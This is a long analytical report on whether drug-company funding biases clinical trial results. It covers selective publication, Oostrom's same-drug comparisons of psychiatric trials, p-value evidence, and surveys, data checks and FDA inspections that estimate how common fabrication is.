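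The evidence is weaker on whether publication depends on which treatment did better. Two follow-ups of ethics-committee approvals gave an odds ratio for publication of 3.1 in favour of studies where the experimental treatment did better, but the interval (0.9 to 11.0) includes no difference. One registry follow-up gave an odds ratio of 11.7 (2.8 to 48.5). Registries often hold no results for unpublished trials, which makes this comparison difficult.

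The few results that Jones and colleagues found for unpublished large trials do not suggest that the trials went unpublished because the treatments failed. Of the 38 trials with results only in the registry, 15 included a statistical analysis of a primary outcome. Nine of those significantly favoured the treatment, and another four met the standard for being not much worse than the comparison. But the companies had chosen to post these results, so they are weak evidence about the 112 company-funded trials with no results anywhere.

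In the American registry, company trials were more likely than others to meet the deadline, but DeVito and colleagues found that overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. That is what one would expect if companies routinely posted results but deliberately withheld a few. It could also happen if companies with the staff to post results had already done so, leaving mostly small firms among the late ones.

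### Positive results in the published trials

Bourgeois and colleagues followed a set of trials and found that, among those with published results, outcomes were positive in 85 per cent of the company-funded trials, 72 per cent of those funded by nonprofit bodies and 50 per cent of those funded by governments. Among the nonprofit-funded trials, the figure was 85 per cent if a company had also contributed and 61 per cent if none had.

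Selective publication could explain much of this if it were extreme. Suppose companies published two thirds of their trials, the rate for the whole sample, and never left out a positive one. Then 85 per cent of their published trials would be positive even if only 57 per cent of all their trials were. But if the odds of publication were 2.8 times as high for positive trials, as in the ethics-committee studies, about 79 per cent of all the company trials must have been positive.

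The same selection would affect government-funded trials. With the same publication rate and odds ratio, the 50 per cent of their published trials with favourable results would correspond to about 42 per cent of all the trials they finished. The gap between companies and governments would be 37 percentage points before selection and 35 after, so equally strong selection could not have created it. Selective publication helps to explain the funding effect only if companies select more strongly than other sponsors. Researchers can test this by comparing trials of the same drugs under different funders.

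Company trials in this sample were also larger, and more of them came late in a drug's development, when earlier trials had already given some evidence that it worked. Both differences could produce genuine successes. In a statement quoted in Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results*, Bourgeois called publication bias "likely a contributing factor", but she also pointed to study design, the choice of patients and the analysis.

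### Why trials go unreported

Academic researchers often say they ran out of time. At Rennes, 42 per cent of the lead investigators who explained missing results gave this reason, and others described logistical problems such as delays in getting the results. Some researchers also expect journals to reject a disappointing trial. Ross and colleagues suggest that researchers also leave such trials unreported because they need promising findings for their next grant application.

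A company may say it did not publish a trial because it had stopped developing the drug or because publication was not a commercial priority. Ross and colleagues note that a sponsor may delay or suppress results that put it at financial risk, and this could also look like a commercial decision.

These explanations can be true and still depend on the results. Companies often drop a drug because its trials went badly, so when a company explains that it discontinued the product, the missing trials may be the unfavourable ones. Similarly, a doctor with three trials to write up and time for only one will probably choose the one with the most interesting result, and may honestly say there was no time for the other two.

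These reasons are hard to separate for trials that stopped early. Among the large trials, 67 per cent of those that ended early had no article, compared with 26 per cent of those listed as completed. In the EU register, the odds of posting results were about half as high for trials that ended early. Some sponsors probably stopped because too few patients joined, which reveals little about the drug. Others may have stopped because the drug was failing or causing harm, which doctors would want to know.

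Self-reports can't settle why trials go unreported. Few of the investigators that Ross and colleagues contacted about missing trials replied, and those with the most to hide have little reason to answer. People who do answer may be wrong about their own work, as most authors in the Danish audit were about the outcomes they had left out. Researchers may also be wrong to expect rejection, since the three leading journals in the study of manuscripts did not favour significant results, but that expectation may still keep them from submitting a trial.

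## The same drugs tested under different funders

Comparing trials of the same treatment with different funders can help show whether companies hide unfavourable results more than other sponsors do. Psychiatry has many such trials. Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and over the next 15 years funded trials that compared it with Prozac, Eli Lilly's best-selling drug. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

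Oostrom (2024), an economist at Ohio State University, uses this example to introduce her method in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*. All 17 trials were double-blind and compared the same two drugs on the same standard outcomes. If Effexor were simply the better drug, it should have won about as often whoever paid for the trial. But a split at least this favourable to Wyeth would occur about one time in eight even if funding made no difference, so she made the same comparison for many other pairs of drugs.

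### Comparing each drug with itself

She started with two large reviews that had searched for every double-blind trial of 21 antidepressants and more than a dozen antipsychotics. They included 732 trials. She obtained the original reports of 656, and 586 of those had the data she needed. Her main estimate uses the 509 published trials, and she adds the other 77 later.

In her data, a drug is sponsored if its maker or marketer funded the trial, had a link to one of the authors, or released the data on its website. Sponsorship is therefore defined separately for each drug in each trial. If Effexor's maker, Wyeth, is the sole funder of a trial comparing Effexor with Prozac, only Effexor counts as sponsored.

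For antidepressants, the outcome is the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, measured at eight weeks or the nearest date reported. The funding effect for one pair of treatments is

(D₁ − C₁) − (D₀ − C₀)

Here D is the result for the drug and C the result for the comparison group. The subscript 1 marks trials in which the drug's maker was a sponsor, and 0 marks the others. When paroxetine's maker was a sponsor, 47 per cent of patients responded to the drug and 31 per cent to placebo. With other funding, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent. The funding effect is therefore (47 − 31) − (25 − 23), or 14 percentage points.

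That example has 29 trials on one side and one on the other. Most of the individual comparisons are as fragile. Of the 25 comparisons between antidepressants, only three have more than one trial on each side. But the funding effect was positive in 31 of all 42 comparisons, which also include antidepressants against placebo and antipsychotics against each other.

Oostrom then combined all the pairs in a regression that adjusted for the year of publication and the rating scale. A drug did 0.17 standard deviations better (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.07 to 0.27) when its maker was a sponsor than when the same drug faced the same rival without its maker's involvement. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to be significantly better than the comparison, and 28 points more likely to be the best treatment in the trial.

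The 0.17 is measured in standard deviations of results across groups of patients, not across individual patients, so it isn't comparable with the effect sizes in the studies of regulators' files. Oostrom describes it as 49 per cent of the average relative efficacy of 0.35, but that average includes the baseline group in each comparison, which scores zero by definition. In the comparisons with placebo, the average was 0.49 and placebo groups made up half the weight, so the drugs themselves must have beaten placebo by about 0.98. The funding effect in those comparisons was 0.27, or about 28 per cent of that difference.

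### How firm the estimate is

Companies tend to test a drug early in its life, when lucky results may have helped it win approval. Later trials would then look worse regardless of who paid for them. When Oostrom adjusted for the time since approval, the estimate fell from 0.17 to 0.14, so timing explains at most about a fifth of the effect. The estimate fell from 0.17 to 0.15 when she stopped counting a drug as sponsored solely because an author had declared a conflict of interest involving its maker.

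The estimate was 0.10 when she gave larger trials more weight. Selective publication would produce that pattern, since small trials give a sponsor more misleading results to choose from. The estimate was 0.22 for the antidepressant trials and 0.09 for the antipsychotic trials, though the antipsychotic result could be due to chance.

The effect was larger in comparisons between rival companies (0.25) than in comparisons between company-funded and independent trials (0.16). This would be expected if each company tilts results towards its own drug. If Wyeth's funding adds to Effexor's lead and Lilly's funding subtracts the same amount, their trials will differ from each other by twice as much as either differs from an independent trial. However, the two estimates are too uncertain to establish that the effect is larger between rivals.

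Drug quality also doesn't easily explain contradictory results from rival companies, since Effexor can't be both better and worse than Prozac. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics* cites a review of antipsychotic trials that shows a similar pattern. The funder's drug came out ahead in nine of ten head-to-head trials, and trials with different funders contradicted one another.

Nejstgaard and colleagues found much less exaggeration when they compared trials within the same meta-analysis, with an average ratio of 0.95. The average response rates in Oostrom's antidepressant data imply a ratio of about 0.68 for trials against placebo and 0.76 for trials against another drug. These figures are rough because few of the trials against placebo had other funding.

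How the two studies classified trials probably explains part of the difference. Nejstgaard and colleagues combined studies that sorted trials by whether the funding was commercial. In a meta-analysis of Effexor and Prozac, Wyeth's trials and Lilly's trials would both count as commercial, and their opposite biases would partly cancel. Psychiatry may also be unusual, because an observer's rating of depression leaves more room for judgement than a blood test.

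Missing information about funders adds further noise. In the later project by Nejstgaard and colleagues, 35 per cent of 4,936 trials did not report their funding. A 2022 review found no study that adequately measured whether the amount of sponsorship matters, according to a post on the PLOS blog Absolutely Maybe. The guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* now asks authors to describe the funder's exact role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of a trial. If authors comply, researchers will be able to test whether a funder's control over a trial matters more than the amount of funding.

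### Adding the unpublished trials

To find out how much of the effect comes from withheld trials, Oostrom first tested whether publication depended on the results, and found that it did for sponsored drugs. Sponsored drugs and other treatments had the same publication rate, 85 per cent. But when a sponsored drug did one standard deviation better, its trial was 15 percentage points more likely to be published. For treatments without a sponsor, the increase was 3 points, which could be due to chance.

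This is weaker evidence about university researchers than it may seem. Only 54 of the 509 published trials had no sponsored drug, so most of the unsponsored treatments were placebos or rival drugs in company trials. The contrast also depends on comparing results within the same pair of drugs. Without that matching, the figures for the whole sample were 9 and 6 points.

Oostrom then repeated her regression with the 77 unpublished trials included. The funding effect fell by about 20 per cent because the unpublished trials show the opposite pattern from the published ones. In the unpublished trials, a drug did about 0.18 standard deviations worse when its maker was a sponsor.

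The 77 are only the unpublished trials that reviewers could find, so she tried to estimate how many others exist. She selected 163 antidepressant trials from ClinicalTrials.gov that were registered between 2006 and 2010 and met roughly the same criteria as her sample. Her data contained results for only 23 per cent of them, which suggests that about four trials exist for every one with known results.

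She had no results for the missing trials, so she copied the 77 known ones to stand in for them:

| Assumption | Copies of each unpublished trial | Fall in the funding effect | Effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only published trials count | 0 | – | 0.17 |
| No other trials are missing | 1 | about 20% | 0.14 |
| Each known unpublished trial stands for four | 4 | about 50% | 0.09 |
| Four trials took place for every trial in the sample | 19 | about 90% | 0.02 |

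Oostrom concludes that withheld trials explain most of the funding effect, but calls the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation with large standard errors. Only the 20 per cent figure comes from actual results. The larger figures depend on how many trials are missing and what they would have found.

### How many trials are missing

The factor of four may be too high. Some of the 163 registered trials may never have started, or may have stopped before producing a usable result, and Oostrom does not list completion as a requirement. Others may have been published after her sample of antidepressant trials ends in 2015. That is five years after the last of the 163 was registered, and about one in ten published trials takes longer than that to appear.

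She cites another study that found results for 22 per cent of registered trials, but it counted results posted in the registry, not journal articles. Still, her low figure is probably not due to a careless search. When she checked 314 registered trials that fitted her criteria but were missing from her sample, she found results or publications for only 19.

Follow-ups of other trials have usually found results for a larger share of them. Bourgeois and colleagues found results for two thirds of the trials in a sample that included antidepressants. At that rate, about 255 trials would be missing in addition to the 509 published ones. That is just over three copies of each of the 77, and the funding effect would fall by a little under 50 per cent. The median follow-up of registry entries found articles for 47 per cent. At that rate, there would be seven or eight copies of each, and the effect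 would fall by somewhere between 50 and 90 per cent.

The 90 per cent figure also depends on applying a ratio from antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 to antipsychotics and to trials from the 1970s and 1980s. Companies may have hidden more in those earlier decades, when no registry existed, but nobody has a list of the trials to check this against.

It's even harder to know what the missing trials found. The known unpublished trials came to light largely through regulators and company records, so many were probably run by companies to get a drug approved. A trial that a university abandoned when its researcher moved away may be very different. If the missing trials resembled the published ones, adding them wouldn't reduce the funding effect. But their results could also be worse than those of the known unpublished trials, since a company might have hidden its worst results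 more thoroughly.

In the largest scenario, copies of the 77 trials supply about three quarters of the data. Because the effect in those trials is negative, adding enough copies would push the overall estimate below zero. The method therefore can't determine exactly how much of the funding effect withheld trials explain. They probably explain at least a noticeable part of the effect in psychiatric drugs, and quite possibly most of it.

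The FDA had approved 23 of the 30 drugs in the sample, and Oostrom calculates that it would have approved two fewer if the drugs' measured efficacy were lower by her estimate of 0.17. This result doesn't fit well with her main explanation, that companies leave some trials out of journals. The FDA already sees those trials, so publishing them would change doctors' decisions more than the agency's.

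### Trial design and favourable comparators

Sponsors might also get better results by designing trials differently. Oostrom recounts a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy that an independent review had found effective for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial that found no benefit. Critics objected that the trial enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's supporters did not expect it to help.

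To look for such choices across her sample, she estimated how each drug's results varied with the trial's size, length, dose and dropout rate, and with the patients' age, sex and initial severity of illness. She then used these estimates to predict the result of every treatment group and tested whether sponsors had chosen conditions that favoured their own drugs. The predicted advantage was 0.006 standard deviations, or 4 per cent of the funding effect.

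The confidence interval for that share runs from −38 to 45 per cent, so observable design could explain anywhere from nothing to nearly half. Many articles also omitted some details, such as the share of women, which was missing for 45 per cent of the treatment groups. Oostrom filled these gaps with the average, which makes real differences harder to detect. She had no data on how closely doctors monitored patients, what other illnesses patients had or how willing they were to keep taking the drug.

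Her data offer little support for the suspicion, raised in earlier research, that sponsors give the rival drug at too low a dose. Differences in dose predicted an advantage of 0.02 for sponsored drugs, with a standard error of 0.03.

Sponsors choose weaker comparison treatments. Oostrom estimated the strength of each comparison treatment from its results in other trials. When a drug's maker was a sponsor, the drug was tested against a treatment 0.13 standard deviations less effective than the ones it was tested against in other trials. *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients With Pediatric Epilepsy*, a more recent review of 25 trials of an epilepsy drug, found a strong association between a trial's funding and its choice of comparator (p = 0.006).

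Weak comparators can't explain the 0.17, because that figure comes from trials that tested the drug against the same comparator. They do add to the apparent funding effect across a whole literature, which may include a company's trial against placebo and a university's trial against an established drug. In Oostrom's sample, though, they seem to add little. When she matched trials only by drug and let the comparator vary, the estimate was 0.18, on a slightly different measure.

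Some features of company trials can make the sponsor's drug look less effective. Companies often run a trial at many sites, and *Antidepressants in paediatric depression* cites studies in which trials with more sites had stronger placebo responses and smaller effects. It also quotes an analysis of antipsychotic trials in which industry sponsorship was associated with smaller effects. A company that runs cautious, well-staffed trials and hides the failures could therefore publish results that look much like everyone else's.

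### Outcome switching and falsification

The decomposition doesn't measure outcome switching. Like Hart and colleagues, Oostrom used the same outcome from every trial, so her estimate didn't depend on which result an article put first. A doctor who relies on each article's headline result may see a larger funding effect than Oostrom found.

Selective reporting of outcomes could still have affected her data. Seventy of the 656 trials were excluded because they lacked usable information on results or sponsorship, and a company may have had a reason not to report the response rate. Companies could also have chosen a favourable way to analyse data from patients who quit, or left out the eight-week result so that reviewers had to use one from another point in the trial.

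Falsified data would look like any other result in this analysis. Oostrom lists data manipulation as one possible source of the part of the effect she can't explain, along with unrecorded features of trial design, lucky early results and noise. If design accounts for 4 per cent of the effect, the unexplained part is 6 per cent when withheld trials account for 90 per cent, and 76 per cent when they account for only 20 per cent. Neither figure is an estimate of how much data was falsified.

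An analyst using this method could mistake the effects of falsification for those of withheld trials. If a company published all its trials but altered data to make the results look better, an analyst who wrongly assumed that many trials were missing would add copies of unfavourable ones until the advantage disappeared, and would conclude that selective publication had caused the advantage. An accurate count of the trials would prevent this mistake.

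### The smaller effect after 2005

The leading journals' registration rule took effect in 2005. If withheld trials cause much of the funding effect, registration should reduce it by making those trials easier to notice. Oostrom found an effect of 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones, a statistically significant difference. The effect was close to zero among registered trials.

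The timing fits, and Turner and colleagues also found less inflation for newer antidepressants. But other things changed in the same years. The 2007 US law required companies to report results, and publishing them became more common. The funding effect declined gradually, as one would expect from any of these causes.

The contrast also depends a good deal on trials from before 1991, which supply 13 per cent of the treatment groups. When Oostrom left them out, the overall estimate fell from 0.17 to 0.10, so some of the decline may have happened long before the registration rule. The estimate for registered trials is also weak. It is based on only about 70 treatment groups from trials of drug pairs whose funding varied, and its difference from the estimate for unregistered trials did not reach the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

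Newer drugs are hard to study this way because independent researchers often test a drug only after its patent has expired. None of the antidepressants without a generic version had pairs with varied funding. Oostrom has made her data and code public, but no independent team seems to have published a reanalysis or repeated the study with other kinds of drug. In an interview with Drug Discovery News, she recommended keeping industry funding and requiring companies to publish every result.

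### P-values from early and late trials

A different approach looks for traces of selection in the results themselves. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, collected 12,621 p-values for the primary outcomes of 4,977 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. They converted each into a z-score:

z = −Φ⁻¹(p/2)

Φ⁻¹ reverses the bell-curve function Φ, so it turns an area under the curve back into a position on it. A p-value of 0.05 becomes a z-score of 1.96, and smaller p-values give higher scores. If researchers pushed results over the threshold, for example by trying several analyses, many scores would cluster just above 1.96.

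Adda and colleagues found no spike in results just past the significance threshold for any type of sponsor. They had first removed Colgate-Palmolive's trials, which reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of 150 results. They judged this to be a data-entry mistake, but it would have looked like manipulation if they had kept those trials. The absence of a spike is good evidence against widespread small adjustments. It is weaker evidence against fabrication, since someone who makes up data has no need to stop just past the threshold.

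They did find a jump in the number of results at 1.96 in phase III trials by smaller companies. Phase III trials are the large, late trials that approval mainly depends on, while phase II trials are smaller and earlier. The number of results stayed higher beyond the threshold, which suggests that the companies had left out some results that fell short. Secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval, showed no meaningful jump.

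The share of company trials with significant results also rose, from 46 per cent in phase II to 71 per cent in phase III, while for universities, government agencies and other non-industry sponsors it stayed at 35 per cent. Companies could produce this rise without hiding any results, because they have good reason not to take every drug into phase III. Suppose 45 of 100 phase II trials succeed. If the company continues with 60 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures, it takes 27 successful drugs and 11 unsuccessful ones into phase III. If every drug then repeats its earlier result, 71 per cent of the phase III trials will succeed.

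To measure this, Adda and colleagues read the protocols of 1,773 phase II trials and looked for a later trial of the same drug for the same disease. They estimated how the chance of continuing rose with the phase II score, then used those chances to predict the phase III results:

| Sponsor | Rise in significant results, phase II to III | Explained by dropping weak drugs | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
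| Ten largest companies | 21.9 points | 85% | 3.4 points |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 points | 29% | 18.4 points |

The 3.4 points for the largest companies could be due to chance, unlike the 18.4 points for smaller ones. Smaller companies were less selective about which drugs they continued with, yet their phase III trials succeeded about as often. Adda and colleagues suggest that smaller companies have more to gain from a misleading result and less reputation to lose. The contrast held under 56 different definitions of a large company.

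The prediction assumes that a drug will on average get the same z-score in phase III as in a similar phase II trial. But phase III trials are usually larger, and quadrupling the number of patients would double the expected score for the same true effect. Drugs that advance to phase III, however, often did well in phase II partly by chance, so their later results should be weaker. These two biases work in opposite directions but may not cancel, so the unexplained 18.4 points are evidence of selective reporting but not a reliable estimate of its size.

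The good result for large companies is compatible with the funding effect in psychiatric trials. Adda and colleagues studied registry results, mostly from trials conducted after 2007, and large companies often post results in the registry that never reach a journal. Oostrom studied published trials, including many from before the registry existed, and found the largest effect in the older trials. She also checked the published trials for a spike at the significance threshold and found only weak evidence of one, which was no stronger for sponsored drugs than for the others.

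## Surveys and data checks on how common fabrication is

Fabricated data leave no gap in a registry and may not produce a suspicious cluster of p-values. To estimate how common fabrication is, researchers instead ask scientists in anonymous surveys whether they have ever made up or altered data, or check the data directly. In most surveys a few per cent of scientists admit to fabrication or falsification, and far more admit to questionable research practices. Data checks can reveal much more, but usually only if the checker can see individual patients' records.

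### What scientists admit

*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled seven surveys that asked scientists about their own conduct. About 2 per cent said they had fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once (confidence interval 0.9 to 4.5). Up to a third admitted other practices, such as dropping data points on a gut feeling or changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* counts three such meta-analyses. The latest, from 2021, put misconduct at 2.9 per cent and questionable practices at 12.5 per cent, but its misconduct figure also includes plagiarism.

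In a 2012 survey, 2,155 American psychologists said whether they had engaged in each of ten questionable practices and guessed how many of their colleagues had. To encourage honesty in one group, the researchers used a formula to score the truthfulness of these answers and gave more to a charity of the respondent's choice for higher scores. In that group 1.7 per cent admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6 per cent of the others, though the difference could be due to chance. The incentive made little difference to admissions of the most common practices, presumably because few people were hiding them. Half the group with the incentive admitted reporting only the studies that "worked", as did 46 per cent of the others. Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues repeated the survey in Italy and found similar rates (*Questionable research practices among italian research psychologists*, 2017).

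The highest rates of admitted fabrication come from a Dutch national survey of 6,813 academics, which Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) describe in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*. An estimated 4.3 per cent had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2 per cent had falsified them. The most common questionable practice was a form of selective publication. Of those to whom the question applied, 17.5 per cent often failed to submit valid negative studies to a journal.

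The Dutch team used a method called randomised response to ask about fabrication and falsification. In its simplest form, each person secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads and says "yes" if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. Suppose 540 out of 1,000 people say yes. About 500 of them said it because their coin landed tails, which leaves about 40 real admissions among the 500 or so people who answered truthfully, or 8 per cent.

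| Survey | Admitted fabrication or falsification | Admitted questionable practices |
|---|---|---|
| Fanelli, seven surveys | 2.0% | up to 33.7% for a single question |
| Meta-analysis of 2021 | 2.9%, including plagiarism | 12.5% |
| American psychologists, no incentive | 0.6% (falsification only) | 91% for at least one |
| American psychologists, with incentive | 1.7% (falsification only) | 94% for at least one |
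| Italian psychologists | – | 88% for at least one |
| Dutch academics, past three years | 8.3% | 51% often used at least one |

The right-hand column mixes people who did something once with people who do it often. In *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier work for often confusing the two. They surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries, and found that involvement in questionable practices was widespread but systematic use was not.

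### Why these rates could be too low or too high

People who have fabricated data have good reason to deny it or to ignore surveys about it. In the Dutch survey, only about 21 per cent of the academics invited at supporting institutions took part. Nazarovets (2026) notes that fear of the consequences leads people to under-report systematically. Fanelli cites a survey of biomedical trainees in San Diego in which 4.9 per cent said they had modified results, but 81 per cent said they would cherry-pick, leave out or invent data to get funding or a publication.

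Some surveys ask scientists about their colleagues so that respondents don't have to admit their own misconduct. In the surveys that Fanelli pooled, about 14 per cent of scientists knew of a colleague who had fabricated, falsified or altered data, but several people may have been describing the same case. A survey that questioned only one researcher per department found 5.2 per cent, which may be too low because nobody sees everything that happens in a department.

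The American researchers tried to correct for denial by taking the geometric mean of three figures: the share of psychologists who admitted falsifying data, the share of colleagues whom respondents guessed had done it, and the admitted share divided by the guessed chance that a falsifier would admit it. The result was 9 per cent. Only 1.7 per cent had admitted falsifying data, so the two figures that rely on guesses must have averaged about 20 per cent, and most of the correction therefore reflects respondents' opinions about other people.

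Admission rates also depend on how the question is worded. When Fanelli counted only questions that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", the rate fell to about 1 per cent. Some scientists apparently altered results to improve them and did not regard the altered results as false. Estimates of questionable practices depend even more on definitions. More than 60 per cent of the American psychologists admitted leaving some outcome measures out of a paper, but a German survey that worded the question and defined prevalence differently found less than 10 per cent. *Scientific Misconduct in Psychology*, a review of 16 prevalence studies, also found that estimates varied with method and scope.

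Randomised response can overestimate a rate. If 20 of the 500 people who should have answered truthfully said yes by mistake, the estimate in the coin example would rise from 8 to 12 per cent. The Dutch results may contain such errors. Among scholars in the arts and humanities, an estimated 0.7 per cent had fabricated data and 6.1 per cent had falsified them, yet an estimated 8.4 per cent had done one or the other, more than the two combined. However, Fanelli cites a survey of economists in which randomised response produced no more admissions than direct questions.

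None of these figures is the share of studies with false data. If 2 per cent of researchers each fabricate one of the 50 studies they run in a career, 0.04 per cent of studies are fabricated. If the same people fabricate half of their studies, the share is 1 per cent. Fanelli thinks repeated fabrication is more likely, since most known fraudsters committed fraud more than once. Both calculations assume one researcher per study, but studies have several authors, any of whom could have altered the data, so the share of affected studies could be higher.

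### Checking the patients' data

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist who edits for the journal *Anaesthesia*, looked for false data in every randomised trial submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports that he found false data in 73 of the 526 trials (14 per cent). He called 43 of these "zombie" trials because he judged them so badly flawed that a journal would have retracted them if the problems had emerged after publication.

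He found problems far more often when he had every patient's measurements. He had a spreadsheet of these for 153 trials, and he found false data in 44 per cent of them and classed 26 per cent as zombies. For the other 373 trials he had only the manuscript and other documents such as the protocol, and the figures were 2 and 1 per cent.

A manuscript alone gives few clues to fabrication. In a randomised trial, the groups' average age, weight and height should differ only by chance, so a checker can calculate whether they are suspiciously similar or different. Carlisle had earlier run this test on more than 5,000 published trials and found extreme values in just over 80, according to *Data in dozens of clinical trials may have been 'deliberately falsified'* in The Pharmaceutical Journal. But of the trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* that contained false data, 84 per cent showed nothing unusual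 on this test. With a spreadsheet of individual patients' data, he could also look for impossible values, copied blocks of rows and sequences of numbers that recurred from one patient to the next.

The contrast between 44 and 2 per cent exaggerates how much spreadsheets help to detect false data, because Carlisle didn't request them at random. Until early 2019 he requested them only from authors whose trials looked suspicious. The journal then began requesting them routinely from the seven countries that sent it the most manuscripts, including China, Egypt and Japan. Selecting suspicious trials can't alone explain the high rate, because he still found false data in more than 40 per cent of the spreadsheets from the later period.

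The 44 per cent figure is also not the rate of fabrication, because Carlisle counted data as false whether or not the authors knew, and his definition included incorrect calculations. The journal published two of the trials after their authors had corrected what seemed to be minor, honest mistakes. Even his "zombie" label covers incompetence as well as lying. Carlisle made the judgements alone, sometimes relying on what he knew of the authors' other work. But he also missed cases. He noticed repeated sequences in one spreadsheet only at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

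Later work at the same journal supports the point about access. *Ask, and it shall be given you* reports that, for nine months from June 2023, the editors requested patient data and statistical code for every trial they sent to reviewers. Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, found that identifying a problematic trial often depended on patient data, which are frequently unavailable after publication. The problematic trials were all run at a single centre but otherwise mostly resembled the rest.

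People who write systematic reviews usually have only the published articles, so they are in the same position as Carlisle was with the 373 manuscripts. In *Can we trust the data?* (2024), he recalls spending two years working from photocopied papers on a Cochrane review of drugs for nausea after surgery. The review included 737 trials and now carries a retraction notice.

### What FDA inspectors find

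FDA inspectors visit clinics that take part in trials and may compare patients' hospital records with the data the clinic sent to the sponsor, which an editor with only a spreadsheet cannot do. Fanelli cites routine audits between 1977 and 1990 in which the agency found serious misconduct by 2 per cent of investigators. In 2013 the agency gave its worst rating to about 2 per cent of 644 inspections, but that rating covers offences such as poor record-keeping and failure to protect patients as well as fabrication.

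Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, investigated what happened to trials after such inspections. He collected documents on 421 inspections with the worst rating, but the agency had blacked out so much that he could identify only 101 of the roughly 600 trials mentioned. He linked specific violations to 57 published trials, and in 22 of these the FDA had cited researchers for falsification or for submitting false information. If the worst-rated inspections of 2013 involved falsification equally often, inspectors found it in a little under 1 per cent of their visits that year. This estimate is rough because Seife's sample depended on which documents he could obtain and which names the agency had left visible.

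The 57 trials produced 78 articles, of which three mentioned the problems. For 59 of the articles, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, so ignorance of the problems doesn't explain most of the omissions. Seife found no later corrections or retractions. Some authors may have removed the bad data without saying so, but he could not tell how often.

One of the trials, RECORD 4, tested the blood thinner rivaroxaban. The FDA inspected 16 of its sites and gave 8 of them its worst rating because it found discarded medical records, falsification and staff who had broken the blinding without permission. The FDA judged the whole trial unreliable, but the journal article on the results mentions none of this.

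### Companies, clinics and universities

None of these surveys or audits gives separate fabrication rates for company trials, contract sites and university trials. Fanelli's review includes surveys of drug-trial authors and of Australian specialists who worked on industry-sponsored research, but his pooled rates don't separate researchers by sponsor. After adjusting for survey method, he found that medical and pharmacological researchers reported more misconduct than other scientists. This could reflect the field, its funding or a greater readiness to talk about misconduct. The Dutch survey covered only people at universities and university medical centres, so it excluded companies' own researchers. An estimated 10.4 per cent of its life and medical scientists had fabricated or falsified data, which shows that the problem is not limited to company employees.

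In Seife's detailed cases, the person who falsified data usually worked at a clinic taking part in the trial. O'Leary (2015) describes an older case in *Policing Research Misconduct*, in which an investigator known as "Doctor 31" said the metal box holding his data had gone overboard from a rowboat and sunk. The FDA discovered that the accident had never happened and that he was not a doctor. But Seife's cases can't show that clinics are more to blame than sponsors, because he looked only at inspections of clinics and left out violations the FDA found by inspecting the companies that run trials.

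A centre that fabricates data usually distorts a company's large multi-centre trial less than it would distort a trial of its own. Suppose a drug's true effect size is 0.20 and one of 40 equal-sized centres invents patients with an effect size of 1.00. The trial's overall effect size would rise only to 0.22. If that centre had run the trial alone, the published effect size would be 1.00. Combining data from many centres therefore helps protect a trial from one dishonest doctor, but not from someone at the sponsor who alters the combined data.

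### Would a large company risk it?

One argument is that large companies have little reason to fabricate data because the risk is too great and other ways of getting favourable results have cost so little. Suppose a false result would earn a company $500 million if undetected, but exposure would wipe out that gain and cost another $5 billion in penalties and lost sales of its other drugs. Fabrication would then pay only if the chance of exposure were below about 9 per cent. For a small firm with one drug and $500 million to lose, it would pay at any chance below 50 per cent.

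Ioannidis (2021), in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, recalls cases in which fraudulent data in one trial destroyed trust in the whole organisation, which ran many others. Fabrication can also lead to prison. Seife describes a researcher who falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's impaired kidneys and liver so that the patient could join a chemotherapy trial. The first dose killed the patient, and the researcher was sentenced to 71 months for fraud and criminally negligent homicide.

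Withholding a trial was far less risky than fabricating data. Before the 2007 US law on reporting results, a company could often leave a disappointing trial unpublished without breaking any rule. After the law passed, many of the results it required still went unposted. Outcome switching, which audits have found in about a third of trials, rarely led to more than a letter to the editor.

The Dutch survey offers some support for deterrence. Academics who thought reviewers were more likely to catch misbehaviour had lower odds of fabricating or falsifying data, with a drop of more than a third for each standard deviation increase in perceived likelihood. Their use of questionable practices was no lower. The finding is a correlation and covers only academics, but it fits the idea that people weigh the risk of detection when they consider fabricating data and hardly think about it when they drop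 a negative study.

However, fabrication may be just as common as withholding and only harder to detect. Anyone can find a missing trial by checking a registry, but Carlisle usually needed the patients' data to find false ones. Exposure also doesn't always have serious consequences. Seife quotes an FDA analyst who complained about the agency's own record: "We have approved drugs ignoring similar data quality issues." If companies expect that response, the 9 per cent threshold in the example above is too strict. The unexplained part of the funding effect in Oostrom's comparison can't show whether fabrication is as common as withholding, because any falsification there is mixed with other causes.

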